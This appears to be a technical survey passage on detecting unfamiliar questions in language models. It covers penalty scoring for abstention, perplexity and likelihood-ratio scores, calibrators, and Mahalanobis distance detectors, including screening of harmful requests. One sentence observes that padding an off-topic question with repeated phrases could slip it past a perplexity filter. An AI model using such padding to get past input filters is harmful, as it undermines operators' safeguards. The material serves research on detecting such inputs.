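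Each threshold gives one such pair, and plotting all the pairs gives a risk-coverage curve. Wen and colleagues list two common ways to reduce the curve to a single number. The area under the curve averages the error rate over all thresholds, so lower is better. Coverage at a set accuracy is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its accuracy above, say, 80%. Operators can use the second number more directly, since they usually have a maximum error rate in mind.

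Free text, such as a summary or an explanation, is rarely just right or wrong, so Ren and colleagues replace the error rate with average quality. To draw their quality-abstention curve, they rank outputs by a warning score, remove the worst-scoring share α, and plot the average quality of the rest. If the score is useful, the curve rises early. For example, suppose five summaries, ordered from most to least suspicious, have ratings of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5. Their average is 3.0. Removing the most suspicious one raises it to 3.5, but removing the next one as well lowers it to 3.3, because that summary was good.

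In their test, paid raters scored 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither perplexity nor unfamiliarity alone separated good summaries from bad ones well, but ranking all the outputs on each score and adding the two percentile ranks gave the highest average quality at almost every abstention rate. As the abstention rate α rose, this combined score removed the chat dialogues and Reddit stories first. It kept almost all the CNN and Daily Mail articles until α passed 0.3, although they too came from outside the training domain. This order was right by the answer standard, because raters gave the CNN and Daily Mail summaries nearly the same marks as the BBC ones (0.62 against 0.70, after division by five) and gave the chat summaries only 0.38.

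The mix of texts also affects this result, because three of the four collections came from outside the training domain. Across all four, one unfamiliarity score correlated at 0.39 with the ratings. On BBC articles alone, it correlated at 0.05, compared with 0.26 for perplexity. The score was therefore good at separating collections of different quality but nearly useless for ranking summaries of the familiar BBC articles. A service that receives 2% outside texts would gain much less from the score than the curve suggests.

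### Scoring rules that make abstention pay

A curve compares detectors, but training and leaderboards usually need one number per model. Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model can't lose by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

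p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal.

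The penalty can change which policy looks better. The table gives the total scores on the 100 questions.

| Policy | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Abstain on the 25 outside questions | 60 | 45 | 15 | −75 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining on outside questions is better than answering them once t exceeds 0.4, because the model gets 40% of them right. At t = 0.9 the model should also abstain on inside questions, because it gets only 80% of those right, unless it can identify the ones it is more likely to get right.

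With a threshold of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the flag lowers the system's score by 10 points. This scoring follows the answer standard throughout, so an assistant that correctly answers the tax question earns a point even if its operator told it to discuss only vaccines. Tests of whether an assistant keeps to a declared scope need a different score.

India's JEE entrance examination uses penalties of this kind, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how researchers apply them to language models. The first is to state the penalty in the question. Otherwise, a model that often abstains scores better when the penalty is high and worse when it is low, so the choice of penalty decides the ranking. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt and do well at every level, which they call "behavioral calibration". The second is to add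 the penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

The proposal rests on a proof by Kalai and colleagues that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention scores zero. They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a plausible made-up answer may still score higher than an honest abstention.

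A comparison of two OpenAI models in the 2026 version of the argument shows the effect on a leaderboard. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a simple method for reducing errors would look worthwhile to a developer who watches the scores. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives each model's average score before and after applying this method.

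| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score at penalty 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers accuracy for all four models but raises their scores when wrong answers are penalized. It raised every score even when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the question; GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty helped the unmodified models by making them abstain more, but they still did not abstain enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

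That comparison also shows a weakness of penalty scores, which is that a system loses no points by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and abstains on everything else. It would never score below zero at any penalty, however few questions it could answer. A penalty score should therefore be reported with a coverage figure.

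The theorem about guessing is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much benchmark scores shape models. The experiment measured how scores change when a model abstains more. It did not test whether developers have rejected methods that increase abstention because of those scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened while accuracy dominated the leaderboards. Other pressures can therefore outweigh the incentive to guess that these scores create.

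*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another source of the incentive besides benchmarks: the human ratings used in later training. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model, which developers train to predict those ratings, learns the same preference. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change this preference.

Another objection is that stated penalties are unrealistic, since people who ask a chatbot about a vaccine almost never add that they want an answer only if it is 90% certain. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use and could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Their three categories are also crude. A wrong date and a dangerous drug dose receive the same penalty, and "probably in autumn, but I'm not sure" fits none of the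 categories well.

It is less clear whether training can produce the flexible behaviour that stated penalties are meant to reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most methods that penalise errors during training use one fixed penalty, which teaches the model a single attitude to risk. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues put the confidence target in the prompt, but the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they already have some of this ability, but their negative scores show that it is far from adequate.

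### How test labels go wrong

All of these measures assume that the labels are right. For the domain standard, researchers usually label a text by the dataset it came from, so the label records the text's source rather than how unfamiliar it is to the model.

Ren and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that translates English into French. They counted a collection of legal texts as outside the training domain because it came from a different source than the training data. One detector, which compared embeddings with those of the training texts and of general web text, had an AUROC of 0.389 on the legal texts, worse than guessing. But the model translated them better than any other collection, including held-out text from its own training source (0.781 against 0.674 on BLEURT, an automatic quality score from 0 to 1). They also shared more of their vocabulary with the training data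 than any other test collection did. The detector was right to pass the legal texts by the answer standard, but its score was a failure by the domain standard, which counted them as outside only because of the collection they came from.

Even a small share of such items limits the measured result. If a tenth of the "outside" questions are indistinguishable from inside ones, a detector that ranks all the others perfectly will score an AUROC of 0.95. A detector that scores higher on this test may be using an irrelevant cue, such as one publisher's formatting.

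Another error is to tune a detector on the same outside questions used to test it. Suppose an operator tries twenty thresholds on a set of questions about tax and football, then reports the best result. That result will overstate how well the detector works, partly because the operator picked the threshold that happened to suit those questions and partly because real users will also ask about other outside topics, such as flu and travel rules. New questions about tax and football would fix only the first problem, so a fair test needs kinds of outside question that were not used in tuning.

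The false-positive rate at 95% detection has this flaw because it sets the threshold using the outside test questions. The metric is fair for comparing two detectors on the same test, but an operator cannot set a threshold that way without a representative sample of outside questions. Setting a threshold that passes 95% of inside questions requires only inside examples, which the operator has.

Comparing two of Ren and colleagues' combined scores helps show how much such tuning can matter. They fitted one, a regression, on a random tenth of the data, which included examples from every outside collection in the test. The other, a sum of percentile ranks, was not fitted to quality scores but did almost as well. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.415, compared with 0.422 for the regression. Fitting on examples from the test collections evidently gave little advantage here. However,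 the percentile ranks depended on the whole list of test texts, whereas a live system could rank a new question only against earlier ones.

Finally, the test outliers may be too easy to detect. In the summarisation experiment, a detector that measured how far a text's embedding was from those of the BBC articles had an AUROC of 0.995 on chat dialogues but only 0.651 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its average over all five outside collections was 0.88, which is a poor guide to either case. The dialogues are far OOD, like the tax question, and the rival news articles are near OOD, like questions about flu vaccines. If most of the out-of-domain questions a chatbot receives are near OOD, its operator should expect an AUROC closer to 0.651.

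## Text probability as a sign of unfamiliar questions

An obvious way to detect unfamiliar questions is to use the token probabilities that a language model computes as it reads them. Training raises the probability of the texts in the training data, and because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, the total probability of other texts must fall. A question unlike the training data should therefore have a low probability. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses this assumption to measure how unfamiliar a statement is, and its main findings stayed the same when it used counts of short word sequences instead.

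### Probability of the question and of the answer

The oldest score of this kind comes from classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the probability of the classifier's favourite label:

MSP(x) = max over k of p(y = k | x)

MSP stands for maximum softmax probability, after the softmax function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. A low MSP is the warning sign, but the value is misleading if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so MSP separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. On text, the AUROC was 0.92 and 0.95 for news stories about unseen subjects, but only 0.75 for posts from unseen newsgroups. For a grammar tagger trained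 on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

Perplexity needs no labels. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A high value is the warning sign.

The formula can score either the question or the answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies it to the answer, with each token's probability conditional on the question. Question perplexity can be low when answer perplexity is high. For example, "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is an ordinary question, so its perplexity should be low, but a model that hasn't learned the date should spread its probability over many dates, which raises the perplexity of any answer. Question perplexity is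 available before the model replies and suits the domain standard, while answer perplexity is closer to the answer standard. MSP belongs with answer perplexity because it measures confidence in a label, not how unusual the input is.

### Why improbable does not mean outside

The case for using question perplexity as a domain detector runs as follows:

1. Training raises the probability of texts that resemble the training data.
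2. A question from inside the domain therefore gets a high probability.
3. A question from outside the domain gets a low one.
4. Nothing else moves the score much.
5. So a threshold on probability separates inside questions from outside ones.

The first premise is broadly right, but the second fails for rare names. When a question is about a little-used drug, the model spreads its probability over thousands of possible drug names, so even a perfect model of medical questions would give that drug's name a low probability.

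The third premise fails for bland text. "What time does it start?" consists of common words in a common order, so a model can predict it from general English whatever subject it was trained on. Repetition is the extreme case. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports a test that added the phrase "and true is true" five times to familiar examples. Measured by perplexity, the altered texts looked more familiar than the originals (AUROC 0.196). Once a phrase has appeared, a model predicts its next appearance easily, and these easy tokens lower the average. Someone could pad an off-topic question in the same way to get it past a perplexity filter.

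Length and style undermine the fourth premise. The probability of a whole text is a product of numbers below one, so longer texts almost always get lower values. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used newsgroup posts as the inside texts and single sentences from film reviews as the outside texts. The raw probability had an AUROC of 0.008, because nearly every short outside sentence got a higher probability than nearly every long inside post. Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length but not the effect of style, as with the slang question about breastfeeding.

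The failures with rare names and bland text have a common mathematical cause. If questions come from a source q and the model's distribution is p, then

average of −log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the source, is how unpredictable its texts are even to a perfect model of it. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits the source and is zero only if the two match. Perplexity reflects the sum of the two terms, but only the divergence relates to unfamiliarity. Rare names raise the entropy, and bland phrases lower it.

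How much this matters depends on the outside texts. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested perplexity on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a large public corpus. The AUROC was 0.99 on Twitter posts and 0.86 on clinical text, but 0.65 on 4chan posts and 0.48 on a collection of reports. The average over five collections was 0.78. Ren and colleagues had also found perplexity worse than chance on one news collection.

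### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang and colleagues remove the entropy term by using two models. The base model has only been through pretraining, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning on the inside data. Their score is the likelihood ratio

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

and a high value is the warning sign. Averaging its logarithm over a source q gives

average of log S(x) = KL(q ‖ p_tuned) − KL(q ‖ p_base)

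The entropy is the same under both models, so it cancels. The remainder is positive if the fine-tuned model fits the source worse than the base model does.

The base model stands in for the outside distribution, p_out, that Zhang and Wischik called for. Using raw probability alone amounts to assuming that outside texts are random strings, since a uniform distribution gives every string the same p_out. Off-topic questions are still human language, which a model trained on trillions of words describes far better than a uniform distribution does.

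Suppose developers fine-tune a base model on medical questions, and users then ask it one question about cooking and one about a rare drug. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Cooking question | Rare-drug question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability per token, medical model | −3.1 | −4.0 |
| Mean log-probability per token, base model | −2.4 | −5.2 |
| Perplexity under the medical model | 22 | 55 |
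| Log-ratio per token (base minus medical) | 0.7 | −1.2 |

The drug question has higher perplexity than the cooking question, so any perplexity threshold that flags the cooking question also flags the drug question. The log-ratio reverses this ranking because fine-tuning made the cooking question less probable and the drug question more probable. A threshold of zero on the log-ratio therefore flags only the cooking question.

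Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On the film-review sentences where raw probability had scored 0.008, the ratio between the Llama models scored 1.000. This test was easy, since an earlier method based on embeddings had also scored 1.000. A harder test used SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, with weather and restaurant requests as the outside class. The ratio raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of inside request, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.917, but the false-positive rate at 95% detection was still 38%. A method that also used the labels of the inside requests scored 0.982.

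The ratio does worse on text that is unfamiliar to both models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on legitimate messages and tested whether it could recognise spam. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991 on the Enron emails but lowered it from 0.960 to 0.866 on text messages. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and the base model also assigns the misspellings low probability, so the two low probabilities cancel in the ratio. *Trust The Typical* (2026) criticises likelihood ratios for this reason, since they assume that the base model covers every anomaly, and for the extra computation of running two models. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on examples of spam, the ratio reached 1.000 on the text messages, but this method requires examples from outside the domain.

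Their last test most closely resembles chatbot use. They took models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine, and mixed questions from each model's field with general ones. The general questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which asks about Wikipedia passages, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. Each model also wrote an answer, so they could compute the ratio from the question, the answer alone, or the answer given the question. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter models.

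| Model and its inside questions | Outside questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, school mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| | BoolQ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| | PIQA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| law-chat, court cases | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| medicine-chat, medical research | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
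| | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

A model's answers can help detect outside questions because a specialised model often treats such a question as if it belonged to its own field. When MetaMath was asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60% of the states have them and finished with "The answer is: 30". Zhang and colleagues favour the answer-alone ratio, which is the safest of the three. However, it did no better than chance for MetaMath on BoolQ, and the question-alone ratio worked better for the medical model. An operator would need examples of outside questions to find out which ratio to use.

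Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results for questions to the questions being short and so containing little information. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.05 means the score separates the two groups well and ranks them in reverse order. This may happen because developers often fine-tune chat models only on the answers. The fine-tuned model would then predict the wording of mathematics questions no better than the base model does, and the ratio would reflect side effects of the training.

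### Perplexity against classifier confidence

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of inside and outside datasets. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier and a GPT-2 language model of similar size on the same inside data, then used the classifier's maximum softmax probability as the confidence score and the language model's perplexity as the other score. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts, where the outside texts came from new classes. On encyclopedia entries from unseen categories, for example, confidence had an AUROC of 0.888 and perplexity 0.754.

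Bayes' rule explains the pattern. If the background features are independent of the label, they cancel out of the label's probability:

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s(x) | y) × p(y)

An ideal classifier of film reviews therefore ignores whether a review is about a film or a restaurant, and its confidence cannot reveal a switch from one to the other. A language model has to predict every word, so it responds to both kinds of feature. This makes a change harder to detect when only a few decisive words differ and the rest of the text looks normal.

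Under the answer standard, the classifier's insensitivity to background is often correct. For example, it classified the Yelp reviews as accurately as film reviews. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting a model to new domains may be more useful than detecting texts from them.

Neither score worked well on texts designed to expose a model's weaknesses. One set consisted of sentence pairs that differed mainly in a word and its opposite. The second sentence was easy to predict because it largely repeated the first, so perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.045. Confidence scored 0.553, because the classifier had learned to treat overlapping words as a sign of agreement and gave wrong answers with high confidence. A simple classifier trained on labelled outside examples could recognise these texts just from which words occurred, and scored 0.973.

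### Confidence on a mixture of questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied how much a few outside examples could help if they came from a different source than the outside questions in the test. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD to answer questions by selecting a span of words from a Wikipedia passage. Their confidence score, MaxProb, was the probability of the best span. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but between 18% and 48% of those from each of the other datasets.

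The system could abstain on any question, and the main measure was coverage at 80% accuracy. With MaxProb, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions at that accuracy. However, accuracy at the same confidence level varied between datasets. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore had to reject good SQuAD answers or accept poor answers to outside questions. When every question came from SQuAD, or none did, this conflict disappeared and MaxProb did nearly as well as the alternative.

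The alternative was a calibrator, a second program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest span probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one outside dataset, then tested it with a different outside dataset. They repeated this for all 20 combinations and averaged the results.

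| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with outside examples added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another outside dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones | 74.9% | 66.6% |

About two-thirds of the calibrator's gain came without any outside data, since even the SQuAD-only version reached 53.7%. The rest came from training on examples of the model's failures on other datasets. From SQuAD alone, the calibrator cannot learn that a confidence of 0.6 can go with a much lower chance of being right. From NewsQA examples, it can learn that this happens and which signs go with it, such as an unusually long passage, and those signs may also hold for TriviaQA. Without passage length as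 an input, coverage fell to 51.7%. Outside data helped most when the datasets were similar, such as TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

Kamath and colleagues also trained the same kind of program, on the same inputs, to recognise outside questions instead of wrong answers. Abstaining on the questions it scored as most unfamiliar gave a coverage of 37.9%, well below MaxProb's. The program applied the domain standard, but the model could answer many of the outside questions.

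These coverage figures are probably somewhat low, because the test accepted only exact matches. With NewsQA in training and TriviaQA in the test, 62% of the most confident errors were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans. The method also works poorly on questions that the passage cannot answer. When Kamath and colleagues added such questions, the calibrator's decisions were right on 54.0% of the mixture, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common category. Those questions looked just like answerable ones, so neither the passage length nor the model's confidence distinguished them.

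### Later results with larger models

More recent language models write their answers instead of picking a span, but their confidence scores have the same weakness. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on questions mostly from SQuAD, then on six other question sets. Under the answer standard, the average log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.80 on the first questions and 0.73 on the new ones. Coverage at 90% accuracy fell from 71.8% to 1.5%, even though Alves and Vermeersch chose the new threshold using the new answers. When the accuracy target is high, a few errors among the highest-scoring answers can use up all the errors it allows. The model was also less accurate on the new questions (65% against 81%), which would lower coverage with any confidence score.

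Alves and Vermeersch also trained a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer. Its coverage at 90% accuracy fell from 85.5% to 39.1% on the new question sets, but it kept far more of its usefulness than the probabilities did, despite having seen no examples from those sets. The classifier requires access to the model's internals, which operators of closed models often lack.

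Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a different confidence score. They showed the model its own proposed answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. They then trained a copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to trivia questions to improve this judgment. With the trained copy, coverage on new questions from the same trivia collection rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among the answers it gave fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

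On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the trained judge also ranked answers better than the original score, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But Terven and colleagues reused the settings that had converted scores into probabilities on the trivia questions, and 43% of the answers that passed were wrong. Under a penalty rule equivalent to Kalai and colleagues', with confidence targets of 65% and 85%, the system's average score was slightly below zero, which is lower than if it had abstained on every question.

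## Distance from familiar questions inside the model

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer, and computes its token probabilities from these vectors. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities alone, but another family of detectors uses the vectors to measure how far a new question is from familiar ones.

### Scoring a new question

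The health department could build such a detector from 10,000 vaccine questions:

1. Run each question through the model and save the vectors from one chosen layer.
2. Average the vectors of each question's tokens to get one embedding per question.
3. Compute the mean of the embeddings, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together.
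4. Embed a new question x in the same way and compute its distance from μ, taking the spread in Σ into account.
5. Flag the question if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95% of held-out vaccine questions stay below.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Strictly, this is the square of the distance, but taking the root would not change the ranking. If the numbers in the embedding are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by its variance and adds up the results. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25:

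- the point (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25
- the point (0, 1.5) scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9

In ordinary distance, (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean as (3, 0). But the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and (0, 1.5) is 3. Squaring these gives scores of 2.25 and 9. If the reference points follow a normal distribution, 95% of them score below about 6, and a threshold at that value would flag only (0, 1.5) of the two points.

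The score also accounts for correlations. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the two numbers usually rise and fall together, so the point (1, 1) scores only 1.1, while (1, −1), which breaks the pattern, scores 10. In *Trust The Typical*, replacing ordinary distance from the safe mean with Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for spread, raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.944 on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones.

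Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a normal score is far from zero. The average score of the reference questions equals the number of dimensions, so an ordinary vaccine question scores about 768 if its embedding has 768 dimensions. The covariance matrix then has 295,296 distinct entries. With fewer than 768 reference questions, the matrix has no inverse, so the operator can't use the formula without modifying it.

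### Subtracting the distance to ordinary text

If the reference embeddings follow a normal distribution, −log p(x) equals a constant plus half of the Mahalanobis distance MD(x). Like perplexity, the distance can therefore be high for a question that is unusual in a way unrelated to its domain, such as being very long.

Ren and colleagues correct for this with the relative Mahalanobis distance:

RMD(x) = MD(x; reference texts) − MD(x; general texts)

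They fit a second mean and covariance to a broad sample of web text and subtract the distance to this second fit from the distance to the first. A positive score suggests that the text is outside the domain. In the two-number example, suppose general text has the same mean but a variance of 4 in both numbers.

| Point | Distance to reference texts | Distance to general texts | Relative distance |
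|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 0.56 | 8.44 |

Unlike the plain distance, the relative distance can distinguish (6, 0) from (0, 1.5), because (6, 0) would be just as unusual in any domain, whereas (0, 1.5) is unusual for the reference texts but normal for general text. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea when they divide a base model's probability by a fine-tuned model's, but the relative distance needs only one language model.

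### Nearest neighbours and angles

A single mean describes the reference set badly if the questions form separate groups. Suppose half the vaccine questions are about side effects and half are about booking appointments. The mean lies between the two groups, perhaps where there are no questions, and an off-topic question at the mean gets the lowest possible score. If the questions have group labels, the operator can measure the distance to the nearest group's mean instead.

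Nearest-neighbour scores need neither labels nor a normal distribution. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) scale every embedding to length 1 and use the distance from the new text to its k-th closest reference text as the score. But the operator has to store and search all the reference embeddings.

Cosine scores compare the directions of embeddings and ignore their lengths. For two embeddings of length 1 with an angle θ between them,

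‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

so the closest neighbour by distance is also the closest by angle. Cosine scores work with very few examples. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a single newsgroup post from each topic. A cosine score then separated newsgroup posts from other texts with an AUROC of 0.991. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5, the same as guessing, because one post per topic gives no information about spread.

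### Detecting unfamiliar articles and translations

Ren and colleagues compared these distances with perplexity on their summarisation model, which they had fine-tuned on BBC news. They computed one embedding from the article and another from the model's summary, and estimated each mean and covariance from 10,000 examples. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing BBC articles from documents in five other collections.

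| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Article, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Article, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Summary, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
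| Summary, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Every distance did better than perplexity on every collection. The biggest gain was on the near-OOD articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the score rose from 0.424 with perplexity to 0.958 with the relative distance of the summary. The dialogues were easy to detect with any distance.

The summary is probably more informative than the article because the model fails in recognisable ways. Given a CNN article, it often wrote "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. No BBC summary resembles that sentence, even though the article itself resembles BBC news. A model can write a stock phrase like this with high confidence, which may be partly why perplexity did not flag it.

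Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to separate BBC embeddings from web embeddings, and it did slightly better still on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. However, it gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores, while the relative distance ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles between BBC news and the dialogues. That ranking helps an operator who wants to answer near-OOD questions and decline far-OOD ones.

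On English-to-French translation, the relative distance of the source text had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of the nine test collections. On the ninth, which consisted of legal texts, no method scored above 0.511. These texts counted as outside the training domain, although the model translated them well. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the words in them also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any collection, and suggest that this overlap contributed to the low scores.

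### Harmful requests and outlier exposure

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used distance to screen requests to Anthropic's early assistants. The reference set contained prompts from crowdworkers who wanted ordinary help, such as editing a document. The outside prompts came from crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful replies.

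They had no natural background collection to subtract, so they subtracted a version of the distance that ignores correlations:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (x − μ)

where D keeps only the variances from Σ. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, both (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a distance of 2 if one ignores the correlation. Their final scores are therefore 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 and 10 − 2 = 8. The subtraction removes the part of the distance that comes from extreme individual numbers and leaves the part that comes from unusual combinations.

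The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Smaller models did worse. When Bai and colleagues also gave the detector ten harmful prompts as examples, the AUROC rose to 0.94. With ten examples, even a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model without them.

This use of known outside examples is called outlier exposure. It helps because distance from the reference set alone can't separate harmful requests from the many that are unusual but harmless. A request for a sonnet about tractors may be farther from the reference set than a request for help with a bank robbery. With harmful examples, a detector can learn which directions in the embedding space distinguish the two.

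The operator loses assurance about other kinds of outside question. A detector built only from helpful prompts is not tied to any particular harm, which Bai and colleagues describe as its main advantage. The figure of 0.94 applies to more prompts of the same type as the ten examples, so it doesn't show whether the detector would catch gibberish, tax questions or a new style of attack. The benefit can be narrow. After learning from cups and skyscrapers, Li and colleagues' image network recognised bottles but not hamsters.

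The original outlier exposure method used a large and varied set of outside examples for this reason. *AP-OOD* notes that such sets are not always available, for instance in a less widely spoken language, and that a poorly matched set can put the boundary in the wrong place. For the health department, ten questions about tax would be a riskier choice than a broad sample of web questions, unless tax were the only outside subject people asked its chatbot about.

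### Pretrained models without fine-tuning

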